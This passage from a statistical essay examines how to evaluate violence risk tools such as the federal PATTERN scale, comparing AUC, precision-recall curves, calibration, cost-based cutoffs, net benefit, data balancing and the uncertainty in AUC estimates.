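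Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same in simulations. They created three tools of different quality and tested each on 10,000 cases at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. Each tool's AUC stayed constant, but its AUPRC changed drastically. They tried to correct the AUPRC by subtracting the floor, dividing by it, or rescaling the area between the floor and 1, but the results still depended on the base rate. The effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each tool's curve, so no single correction works for every tool.

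The PATTERN data show how comparing precision across racial and ethnic groups could mislead. Among Native American men, a random score would have a PPV of 27.5%, higher than the 24% the actual scale reaches among Asian men at the current cutoff. Yet the scale ranks Asian men much better, with an AUC of .79 against .66 for Native American men. *SubROC* (2025), which presents a method for finding subgroups where a model does unusually well or badly, also reports that a subgroup's AUPRC depends on its ratio of positives to negatives.

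Another proposed solution, the precision–recall–gain curve, rescales both axes to remove the dependence on the base rate. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox that includes a version of it, warns that the area under the curve is often undefined when the sample is small and the outcome is rare. Many local studies of violent arrest have both a small sample and a rare outcome.

### What the curve makes visible

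Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of a tool when one class is much larger than the other. When there are many negatives, a large increase in false positives may barely change the false positive rate. The women's PATTERN scale has a false positive rate of 6.6% at its current cutoff, which looks low on a ROC plot. The precision–recall curve shows that 82% of the flags at that cutoff are wrong.

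Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed the same thing with simulated data. One of their tools identified 500 of 1,000 positives with a false positive rate of 16%, which is the same point on the ROC curve however many negatives there are. With 1,000 negatives, the tool produced 160 false positives and had a PPV of 76%, but with 10,000 negatives, it produced 1,600 false positives and had a PPV of 24%.

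Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the PPV from a point on it. They are right, but a judge or case manager is unlikely to do the calculation. Saito and Rehmsmeier also attribute the problem to viewers misreading the ROC curve, not to an error in the curve. The precision–recall curve is better for showing what will happen in a specific court or prison.

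A precision–recall curve contains no more information than an ROC curve. Davis and Goadrich proved that for a given dataset, each point on one curve corresponds to one point on the other, except where sensitivity is zero. They also proved that if one tool's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of their precision–recall curves. In that case, the tool with the larger area under the ROC curve also has the larger area under the precision–recall curve.

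When the curves cross, the ranking with the higher AUC can have a much lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUC of .813 and an AUPRC of .514, because it places more than half of the positives near the top. The other has an AUC of .875 but an AUPRC of .038.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a real case of this when they tested five programs that look for the genes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. The test data came from a worm's genome and had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives.

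| Program | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| RNAmicro | .886 | .054 |
| MiRFinder | .772 | .106 |
| ProMiR | .711 | .035 |
| miPred | .707 | .024 |
| RNAfold | .706 | .015 |

RNAmicro had the highest AUC, but MiRFinder was more accurate among the highest-ranked candidates. When MiRFinder found about a quarter of the genes, about a quarter of its flags were correct, while the PPV of the other programs was close to the baseline of 0.8%. A laboratory that could test only a few candidates would do better with MiRFinder.

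### How the two areas weigh ranking mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that the AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing both areas in a similar form:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of everyone flagged)

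To calculate the average used in the AUC or the AUPRC, an analyst sets the cutoff at each positive's score in turn and finds the false positive rate there. For the AUC, the analyst averages those rates. For the AUPRC, the analyst first divides each rate by the share of people the tool would flag at that cutoff. That share is small near the top of the list, so a false positive rate of 1% lowers the AUPRC much more there than near the bottom. The AUPRC is also the average of the PPVs at those cutoffs, because the same division can be used to calculate a PPV. At PATTERN's current cutoff for men, multiplying the false positive rate (0.381) by the share of negatives (0.811) and dividing by the share flagged (0.456) gives about 0.68, which is the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus the PPV.

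Suppose a tool ranks ten people, and the two who are later arrested for violence are in second and sixth place. Each is just below someone who is not arrested, so the ranking contains two mistakes, each correctable by swapping the two neighbors.

| Ranking | Places of the two positives | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 2 and 6 | .69 | .42 |
| First and second place swapped | 1 and 6 | .75 | .67 |
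| Fifth and sixth place swapped | 2 and 5 | .75 | .45 |

Each swap corrects one of the 16 pairs of a positive and a negative, so both swaps raise the AUC by the same amount. The AUPRC here is the average of the PPVs at the two positives, which are 1 out of 2 and 2 out of 6 in the original ranking. The swap at the top raises the first to 1 out of 1, while the lower swap raises the second only to 2 out of 5.

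McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking always raises the AUPRC more than correcting a lower one. This isn't quite true, because a swap also changes how many people rank above the positive. If eight people are ranked with positives in fifth, sixth and eighth place, moving the last positive up to seventh gives an AUPRC of .321, while moving the first up to fourth gives .319. But such exceptions arise only when the PPV is higher further down the list, and PATTERN's PPV falls with each step down in risk level.

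The AUPRC gives extra weight to the cases ranked as highest risk, whatever the base rate. Whether that is appropriate depends on which mistakes matter for the decision, and can't be determined from the rarity of the outcome alone.

### Groups with different base rates

This extra weight can affect groups unequally. Suppose a developer repeatedly adjusts a tool to raise its AUPRC, and the tool scores people from two groups. McDermott and colleagues argue that if one group's base rate is low enough, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group. They assume that scores in the low-base-rate group are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequency of the outcome. If that group's base rate is 1%, at most 2% of its members can have a score of 50% or more, so few are near the top, where corrections raise AUPRC most.

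They tested this on simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one version, they made 50 corrections, each time fixing the mistake whose correction would raise the chosen metric most. In another, they made 25 rounds of changes, each time generating 15 slightly shuffled rankings and keeping the best. When they chose changes by AUC, the ranking improved in both groups. When they chose by AUPRC, the 5% group's ranking improved more than the 1% group's, which got worse in the second version. The simulated groups had only 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group had just one or two positives. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size might be different in a large dataset.

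Results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets, including the COMPAS recidivism data, and compared groups by sex and race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to rank the group with the higher base rate better, and whether this tendency was stronger than for models with a high overall AUC. The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the predicted pattern appeared where the base rates differed more. Across the datasets, the strength of the pattern was closely related to the difference in base rates (a rank correlation of .905).

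The simulated groups' base rates had a ratio of five to one, and none of these real groups differed nearly as much. In the PATTERN data, the ratio is 1.9 between Black and white men and at most 3.1 between any two groups of men. Choosing a version of PATTERN by its AUPRC would risk favoring groups with more recorded violence, but these experiments don't show that the effect would be large.

### The claim that rarity inflates the AUC

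McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision–recall curve but never said its area should replace the AUC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, still calls the AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance because the false positive rate has all the negatives in its denominator.

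In *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) predicted violence in a Dutch psychiatric ward, where patients were violent in 425 of 4,280 admission periods. Their models had AUCs of about .79 and AUPRCs of about .3, while random guessing would give an AUPRC of about .10. The researchers preferred the AUPRC because they thought the many periods without violence artificially raised the AUC, but adding more such periods with the same mix of scores doesn't change the AUC.

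The AUC does rise if the added negatives are unusually easy to rank. Suppose researchers doubled the number of men without a violent rearrest in the PATTERN data by adding men who all scored below every man with one. The AUC would rise from .770 to .885. The AUPRC would stay the same, as would the PPV at all three cutoffs, because none of the new men would be flagged. When Richardson and colleagues added very low-scoring negatives to data on antibodies, the AUC rose and the AUPRC did not change. They rightly describe the higher AUC as a correct measure of an easier task, but a reader could still mistake it for an improvement in the tool, so the AUPRC is the safer measure in this situation.

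Medical statisticians have mostly defended the AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling it misleading when an outcome is rare. They object that the AUPRC ignores true negatives and mixes how well a model separates people with how useful it is. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes the AUC but not the AUPRC among the essential things to report. Van Calster and colleagues also say that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

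### Choosing by use

Researchers often compare models before anyone has decided how to use them. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for this, since there is no reason yet to value correcting one misranked pair over another. But treating all pairs equally is also a choice. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) argues that one curve is objectively better than another only if it is never below it, and that any measure that can rank any two curves, including the AUC, reflects somebody's priorities. The AUC is still a sensible default, particularly for comparing studies from places with different base rates. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model's AUC is .934 at base rates of both 50% and 5%, while its average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC, falls from .918 to .463.

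If a program has a fixed number of places for the people with the highest scores, mistakes near the top of the list matter most. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models for this reason and reports the AUC beside it. The AUPRC suits this purpose better than the AUC, but it still covers much more of the list than the program can use. In the PATTERN data, about three-fifths of the women's AUPRC comes from violent rearrests among those who scored below the current cutoff.

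Counting how many positives would get a place is more direct. If a program had 56 places and took the women at the high level, it would reach 12 who went on to have a violent rearrest, compared with about three if it chose at random. With 389 places for women at the medium and high levels, it would reach 69, compared with about 22 at random. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when places must benefit different groups fairly, because the AUPRC is weighted toward groups with high base rates. An overall AUC doesn't show who gets the places either, but counting the positives reached in each group would.

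Richardson and colleagues suggest another measure for the top of the list, the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below some limit, such as 10%. This partial area doesn't change with the base rate if the score distributions stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed limit is hard to justify, because the tolerable false positive rate depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, a false positive rate of 10% produces about five mistaken flags for every positive in the population. At the men's base rate, it produces fewer than one mistaken flag for every two positives. A 10% limit would also exclude all three of PATTERN's cutoffs for men.

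When missing a case is the greater worry, as Mosteiro and colleagues believed it was on their ward, the AUPRC is a poor choice because it gives little weight to positives with low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC instead. It suits this use better, but it weights all positives equally, and those with low scores should count for more here. The right-hand end of the precision–recall curve is more helpful because it shows the PPV at cutoffs that miss few cases. To catch 99% of the men who had a violent rearrest, the Bureau would have to flag 84% of all men, and 22% of those flagged would have had one. To catch 84% of the women who did, it would have to flag 53% of all women, and 9% of those flagged would have had one.

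## Predicted probabilities, the costs of errors and the choice of cutoff

To choose a cutoff well, an agency needs an accurate estimate of each person's risk and a view of how bad each kind of mistake is, and the AUC provides neither.

### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. PATTERN gives points rather than probabilities, but the share of people at each risk level who had a violent rearrest can be used as the predicted probability. Over three years, those shares for women are 1.9% at minimum risk, 7.3% at low, 17.1% at medium and 21.4% at high. If each woman's predicted risk is the share for her level, the predictions add up to 285 violent rearrests, the actual number.

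If every prediction were halved, the predictions would add up to only about 143, which is far too low. The AUC from the four levels would still be .699, because it depends only on the order of the women, which halving doesn't change. Good calibration isn't enough on its own either. A model that gave every woman a risk of 5.5% would be right on average, but its AUC would be .5.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe the usual checks of calibration. The calibration intercept is the amount one would have to add to the log-odds of every prediction to make the predicted total match the observed one. The ideal is zero, and a negative intercept means that the predictions are too high. For the halved predictions it would be about 0.7. The calibration slope is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and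 above 1 when they are too close to the average. A calibration curve plots observed frequencies against predicted ones.

Calibration applies only to a particular outcome, period and group of people. Among men at PATTERN's medium level, 21.1% had a violent rearrest within three years but only 7.8% within one, so a predicted probability that is right for three years is far too high for one year.

The National Institute of Justice also tests whether the same score means the same thing for different racial and ethnic groups. It found that the general scales overpredict rearrest for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. On the men's violent scale, by contrast, Black men had a higher rate of violent rearrest than white men at all four risk levels, including 24% compared with 19% at the medium level. Some of this gap may arise because Black men scored nearer the top of each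 level, and recorded arrests also depend on policing.

### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

Let *r* be a person's risk, C_FN the harm of a missed case and C_FP the harm of a mistaken flag. Not flagging the person has an expected cost of *r* × C_FN, and flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − *r*) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice when the first is larger, which works out to:

*r* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

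If a missed case is as bad as ten mistaken flags, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, the usual software default. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues start from the cutoff instead, noting that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Below, "the weight of a miss" means the ratio C_FN ÷ C_FP.

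The base rate does not appear in this formula. With a weight of 10, a person with a 12% risk should be flagged whether the average risk in the group is 2% or 20%. But when the outcome is rare, fewer people have a risk above the cutoff.

The formula for the total cost is the one for the overall error rate with a price on each kind of error:

total cost = positives × miss rate × C_FN + negatives × false positive rate × C_FP

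Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print a version of this formula that appears to swap the two groups, multiplying the miss rate by the number of negatives and the false positive rate by the number of positives. They add that the formula gives the number of wrong predictions if the two costs are equal, so we can check it. For the women's PATTERN scale, the version above gives the correct number of errors, 216 + 320 = 536, while their version gives about 3,711.

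The same swap affects their rule for finding the best cutoff on a ROC curve. Lowering a cutoff is worthwhile as long as the extra positives caught, times C_FN, outweigh the extra negatives flagged, times C_FP. The best cutoff is therefore where the slope of the curve falls to:

(negatives ÷ positives) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

For women, with a weight of 10, the required slope is 17.1 ÷ 10, or about 1.7. The slope of the women's curve is 3.5 across the medium level and 1.3 across the low level, so the cutoff should fall between those levels, as the Bureau of Prisons has set it. With the two groups swapped, the required slope would be about 0.006, and the rule would mean flagging every woman. The mistake doesn't affect their broader point that any cutoff implies a judgment about the costs of errors.

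### The weights implied by PATTERN's cutoffs

The cost formula can also be used to infer the relative costs that a cutoff implies. Someone who flags people at medium risk but not those at low risk is acting as if the best cutoff lies between the two groups' risks. Among women at the low level, 12.7 had no violent rearrest for each one who did. At the medium level, the ratio was 4.8 to 1. The current cutoff therefore implies that, for women, a missed case is between about 5 and 13 times as bad as a mistaken flag.

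| Who gets a flag | Women: implied weight of a miss | Men: implied weight of a miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 3.7 to 4.8 | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| Medium and high (current) | 4.8 to 12.7 | 3.7 to 8.7 |
| Low, medium and high | 12.7 to 53 | 8.7 to 65 |

The ranges are wide because the published figures are averages for whole levels. A woman with exactly 12 points, the lowest medium score, probably has a risk somewhere between the two averages, but the counts don't show where.

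Nobody seems to have chosen these weights. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the Justice Department used the base rates of recidivism to set the cutoffs for the first version of PATTERN.

The ranges of implied weights for men and women overlap, although the women's scale misses 76% of the violent rearrests and the men's misses 22%. Most of that difference can arise from the base rates alone, so it doesn't show that the Bureau is much more tolerant of missed cases among women. The next table shows the best cutoff under the two-bell-curve model for an invented tool with an AUC of .77 and a weight of 6, which is within both ranges.

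| Base rate | Share flagged | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18.9% (men) | 49% | 20% | 42% |
| 5.5% (women) | 8% | 69% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 93% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are close to PATTERN's actual results, with 46% of men and 7.5% of women flagged. The same tool and weights can produce a low miss rate in one group and a high one in another. In a pretrial court where 2% of defendants have a violent arrest, the best cutoff would miss nearly all of that 2%. An agency that finds this unacceptable can give missed cases more weight and accept more mistaken flags, or look for a tool that ranks people better.

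### Net benefit

Net benefit turns the weight of a miss into a score for any cutoff. It counts each correct flag as 1 and subtracts each mistaken flag divided by the weight:

net benefit = true positives − false positives ÷ weight of a miss

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of people, but the counts are easier to follow. At the current cutoff for women, with a weight of 10, the result is 69 − 320 ÷ 10 = 37, which is as good as correctly flagging 37 women and flagging no one by mistake.

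| Who gets a flag | Women, weight 1 | Women, weight 10 | Women, weight 20 | Men, weight 10 | Men, weight 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | −32 | 8 | 10 | 3,307 | 3,618 |
| Medium and high (current) | −251 | 37 | 53 | 4,084 | 4,627 |
| Low, medium and high | −2,259 | −10 | 115 | 4,261 | 5,417 |
| Everyone | −4,587 | −202 | 41 | 3,807 | 5,231 |

With a weight of 1, every way of flagging women is worse than flagging no one, so each fails Meehl and Rosen's test of clinical efficiency. With a weight of 10, the current cutoff is the best of the five options for women, and flagging the low level as well would do slightly more harm than good. With a weight of 20, including the low level is best.

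Someone who thinks a missed case is 20 times as bad as a mistaken flag should prefer flagging every man to using the current cutoff, because flagging every man has a net benefit of 5,231, compared with 4,627 for the cutoff. At any given weight, a tool helps only if it does better than both flagging everyone and flagging no one. Since people disagree about how much weight to give a missed case, analysts often plot net benefit over a range of weights, in a graph called a decision curve.

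Net benefit can also be negative for flags in use. In Bernalillo County, the official violence flag was correct for 8.7% of the people it flagged, or about 10.5 mistaken flags for each correct one. If one correct flag counts as much as 10 mistaken ones, using this flag is slightly worse than flagging no one.

The weight is hard to choose because C_FN should be the harm that a flag would prevent, which can be much less than the harm of a violent offense. Suppose someone considers a violent offense 100 times as bad as wrongly denying a prisoner extra time credits. If denying the credits prevents one in 20 of the violent offenses that flagged people would otherwise commit, the weight is 5. The revalidation data don't show how many offenses denying the credits prevents, if any.

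### Two forecasts of violence with stated cost ratios

Developers rarely say how they weigh the two kinds of error. The criminologist Richard Berk does, and two of his studies show that violence is hard to predict even with large datasets and modern methods.

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) used the records of 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area, of whom 10% were later arrested for a violent crime. They trained a boosted model on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The model forecast one of three outcomes: no arrest, a nonviolent arrest or a violent arrest. Officials had provisionally decided that all errors should count equally, and Berk and Elzarka weighted the data to reflect this.

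The model misclassified about three-quarters of the people who had a violent arrest, among both white and Black people. When it forecast a violent arrest, it was wrong 79% of the time for white people and 77% for Black people. It was better at identifying people who would not be arrested. A forecast of no arrest was wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 43% if it had made that forecast for everyone. Berk and Elzarka note that giving the rare cases more weight could identify more of them, but the equal cost ratio would no longer hold.

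Yet the forecasts of violence don't fit well with equal costs for all errors. Of the 5,831 white people in the test data who were forecast to have a violent arrest, 21% had one and 43% had no arrest at all. Changing all of these forecasts to "no arrest" would have reduced the number of errors by 1,301.

The second study has a similar problem, which is easier to see because there are only two outcomes. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, Berk and Sorenson (2019) studied 22,449 people whom police in one city had recorded as perpetrators of intimate partner violence in 2013. They used each person's first incident of the year to forecast whether that person would injure a partner in a later incident, and about 5% did.

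An ordinary logistic regression gave nobody a risk above 27%, so with a cutoff of 50% it flagged no one. Berk and Sorenson then trained a boosted model with a cost ratio of 10 to 1, as a placeholder for whatever ratio policymakers might choose. The results for the 2,449 people in the test data were:

| | Forecast: injury | Forecast: no injury |
|---|---:|---:|
| Later injury | 67 | 77 |
| No later injury | 763 | 1,542 |

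The model was wrong in 92% of its forecasts of injury. It also missed 77 of the 144 injuries, or 53%. The paper gives this figure as 47%, which is the share the model caught.

Berk and Sorenson confirm that they achieved the intended ratio by dividing the 763 false positives by the 77 misses, which gives 9.9. But the ratio of the two error counts is different from the weight of a miss. The women's PATTERN scale has only 1.5 false positives for each miss, although its cutoff implies a weight of at least 4.8. The choice of cutoff should depend on how many mistaken flags it takes to get one more correct flag. Berk and Sorenson's forecast produced 11.4 mistaken flags for each correct one, so with their stated weight of 10, the net benefit is 67 − 76.3, or about −9. This is slightly worse than flagging no one, though with only 144 injuries the difference could easily be chance. A higher cutoff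 might do better.

Berk and Sorenson call the boosted model a dramatic improvement over the logistic regression. However, the boosted model used the 10-to-1 cost ratio, while the logistic regression used a cutoff suited to equal costs. A fairer comparison would use a cutoff of 9.1% for the logistic regression, whose highest predictions were well above that.

The boosted model's probabilities also can't be read as actual risks. They ranged from about 30% to 70%, in a group where about 6% of people later injured a partner. Among those with a predicted risk above 50%, 8% did. The model applied the cost ratio by giving the rare cases more weight, which raises everyone's predicted risk.

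### Cost weights within the AUC

The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that using the AUC means making an implicit assumption about the costs of errors, and that this assumption differs from model to model.

If a tool is calibrated, each predicted risk is the best cutoff for one particular weight. A risk of 9.1%, for example, is the best cutoff for a weight of 10. Hand imagined a user who doesn't know the weight in advance but will always choose the best cutoff for it. One can then average the harm from errors over many possible weights, with the harms of one error of each type scaled to add up to 1. Hand showed that 1 minus the AUC is proportional to this average if each weight counts according to the number of people whose predicted risk is the best cutoff for it.

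If the observed rates at PATTERN's four levels are used as predicted risks, the weight that matches the high level for men is 1.6. Because 29% of men are at that level, this weight makes up 29% of the average for men. For women, a weight of 53, which matches the risk at the minimum level, makes up 47% of the average, and the weight for the high level makes up only 1%. These are different groups of people, but two tools that score the same people would also spread their predicted risks differently. Hand objects that the harm of a missed violent offense doesn't depend on which tool missed it, so comparing tools by AUC is like measuring them with different rulers. He proposed an alternative, the H-measure, which uses one fixed set of weights for every model.

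Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that this result depends on assuming that users always choose the best cutoff. If the cutoff is instead set at a randomly chosen person's score, regardless of the costs, the AUC is directly related to the expected cost of errors, and the weights don't vary by model. Another reply is that the AUC has a clear meaning that doesn't involve costs, since it is the share of pairs that a tool ranks correctly.

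These replies successfully defend the AUC as a measure of ranking, but they don't help agencies choose a cutoff, since few would want to place one at random. The H-measure also has a limitation, because someone still has to choose the fixed weights. An agency that can name a plausible range of weights can instead calculate the net benefit for each of them.

### Balancing the training data

Many developers treat class imbalance as something to correct before training a model. They can discard negatives at random until the two groups are the same size (undersampling) or duplicate positives at random (oversampling). Giving each positive more weight in training has much the same effect as duplicating it. A method called SMOTE creates artificial positives by blending the records of real ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works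 citing the paper that introduced the method.

Balancing changes what the predicted probabilities mean. If a developer balances the women's data by weighting each positive 17.1 times as heavily as each negative, the model learns odds that are 17.1 times too high for everyone. A woman with an average risk of 5.5% then gets a predicted risk of 50%.

| PATTERN level, women | Actual risk | Apparent risk after balancing |
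|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum | 1.9% | 24% |
| Low | 7.3% | 57% |
| Medium | 17.1% | 78% |
| High | 21.4% | 82% |

The correction is to divide out the change in the odds:

true odds = model's odds × [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*b* in training ÷ (1 − *b* in training)]

With balanced data, the last bracket equals 1, so the corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the real base odds. An apparent risk of 78% has odds of about 3.5. Multiplying by the real base odds of 0.058 gives odds of about 0.21, or a risk of 17%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and in data on stroke patients, the corrected models generally gave better calibrated predictions than the uncorrected ones, with the same AUC.

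Balancing the data can get a model to flag people, but so can lowering the cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 50%, a model trained on balanced data would flag women at the low, medium and high levels and miss only 16% of the violent rearrests. A model trained on the original data would flag the same women with a cutoff of 5.5%. With either method, the developer counts a missed violent rearrest as about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, which is also the weight implicit in balanced accuracy.

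Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this in simulations with logistic regression. They created 24 scenarios in which 30%, 10% or 1% of people had the outcome, and trained models on the original data and on data balanced in three ways. Balancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling, which throws away data, often lowered it. The balanced models greatly overestimated risk. If balancing only multiplied the odds, the calibration intercepts would be about −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6 at the three base rates. The observed medians were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. Adjusting the intercept almost always fixed the average prediction.

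They also show the practical effect with data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumors, 20% of which were malignant. With a cutoff of 50%, the models trained on the original data detected only about 30% of the malignant tumors. Either balancing the data or lowering the cutoff to 19% raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75%, with false positive rates of 22% to 26%. But the models trained on balanced data gave probabilities that were too high, and a doctor who used them with a cutoff of 30% or more would have done worse than one who treated no one.

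In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, including more flexible models, in 18 simulated scenarios with outcomes as rare as 2%. On average, no model trained on balanced data was better calibrated than the same kind of model trained on the original data. But balancing did improve the ranking for two algorithms, random forests and support vector machines, when the outcome was rare. After recalibration, a few of these models were slightly better overall than those trained on the original data.

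Simulations may not resemble real records, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing typically lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. When the models predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC from .88 to .91 but also raised the mean squared error from 0.016 to 0.118. They tested only full balancing, so a milder adjustment might do less damage. None of these studies used criminal records, though balancing changes the odds by the same arithmetic in any subject.

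Studies disagree about how easily the damage can be repaired. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration didn't always work, while *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of five datasets, found that a single recalibration step eliminated the damage. The results may differ because Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which can't correct predictions that are too extreme, while the later study used methods that can also change the slope or shape of the calibration curve. The later study also found that the correction for the base rate works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial positives change the mix of characteristics among positives as well as their number. Recalibration doesn't improve a flag's likelihood ratio, so there is little reason to balance the data and then correct the predictions unless balancing has improved the ranking.

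Balancing is most misleading when it is applied to the test data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Synthetic cases blended from the same real people can then appear in both parts, and the test data have an artificial base rate. In a balanced test, a flag on the women's PATTERN scale would appear to be right 79% of the time, but among the women who actually left prison it was right 18% of the time.

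## How few events and imperfect records limit what can be known

Even results from real, unbalanced test data are estimates. Of the 5,157 women in the PATTERN data, 102 had a violent rearrest within one year, so any estimate of how well the scale identifies such women is based on those 102. The data also cover only arrests, which are an imperfect record of violence. Pretrial studies have a further limit, because they can't observe what people in jail would have done if released.

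### The standard error of an AUC

The one-year AUC of the violent scale for women is .760, and the National Institute of Justice gives a 95% confidence interval of .716 to .804. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. The data cover a full year of releases, which counts as a sample because the Bureau of Prisons also uses the scale on women who will leave in other years. The AUC from one year's releases only estimates how well the scale will rank those women.

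The 102 women with a violent rearrest and the 5,055 without one form 515,610 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the AUC would be about .0006 and its confidence interval would be very narrow. But each of the 102 women appears in 5,055 pairs, so a few women with unusual scores can change the result in thousands of pairs.

Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave a formula that allows for this in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. With *m* positives, *n* negatives and an AUC of *A*:

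standard error² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*m* × *n*)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, approximately *A* ÷ (2 − *A*). Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives, approximately 2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*).

When there are many negatives, the last term in the square brackets outweighs the other two, and its *n* nearly cancels the *n* in the denominator. The standard error is then close to √[(Q₂ − *A*²) ÷ *m*], which doesn't depend on the number of negatives. For an AUC of .760, this is about 0.28 ÷ √*m*.

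| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUC of .760 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 102 | 102 | .034 |
| 102 | 1,000 | .028 |
| 102 | 5,055 (actual) | .028 |
| 102 | 50,550 | .028 |
| 408 | 5,055 | .014 |

Ten times as many negatives would make almost no difference, while four times as many positives would halve the standard error.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print the formula with the number of positives in both places, but the last term should use the number of negatives. For these women, their version gives a standard error of about .005 instead of .028. Their version can't be right, because with enough negatives it would give a standard error near zero even with only one positive.

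An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of .760 runs from .705 to .815, somewhat wider than the published one. Hanley and McNeil's approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that scores follow exponential curves. Under the two-bell-curve model, the standard error would be about .024, closer to the .022 that the published interval implies.

For men, the one-year AUC is .767, with an interval of .758 to .775. There were 2,753 men with a violent rearrest, 27 times the number of women. The men's interval is about 5.2 times narrower than the women's, which matches the square root of 27.

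These intervals limit what one can conclude from small differences. The data can't show whether the scale for men ranks people better than the one for women at one year, because the gap of .007 is much smaller than the women's standard error. The label "strong" is also uncertain for some groups of women. Among those legally eligible for extra time credits, the three-year AUC is .730, with an interval of .698 to .762, so the true value could easily be below the .714 threshold.

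### Too few events or too low a rate?

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues state that AUC values vary widely when one class is much larger than the other. This is true if the total number of people is fixed. With 1,000 people and an AUC of .75, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of .015 if half of them are positives and .041 if only 5% are. (The misprinted formula would give .011 in the second case, which would mean that imbalance makes the AUC more precise.)

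But the standard error rises because there are only 50 positives. Adding 900 negatives to a sample of 50 positives and 50 negatives would make the classes much less balanced, yet the standard error would fall from .049 to .041. The men's one-year data are also quite unbalanced, with 11.8 negatives for every positive, and their AUC is precise to within about .01.

*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used simulations to separate the number of events from their rate. Minus (2023) describes the design of an earlier version in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*. The data came from about 3.1 million patients with mental health visits, and the models used 149 predictors to forecast suicide within 90 days. Minus drew samples of 5,000 to one million people and set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%, which gave between 23 and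 9,181 events. For every setting, Minus fitted logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients) and random forests to 500 or 1,000 samples. Minus estimated the AUC from each sample by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, and compared it with the AUC on one million other people.

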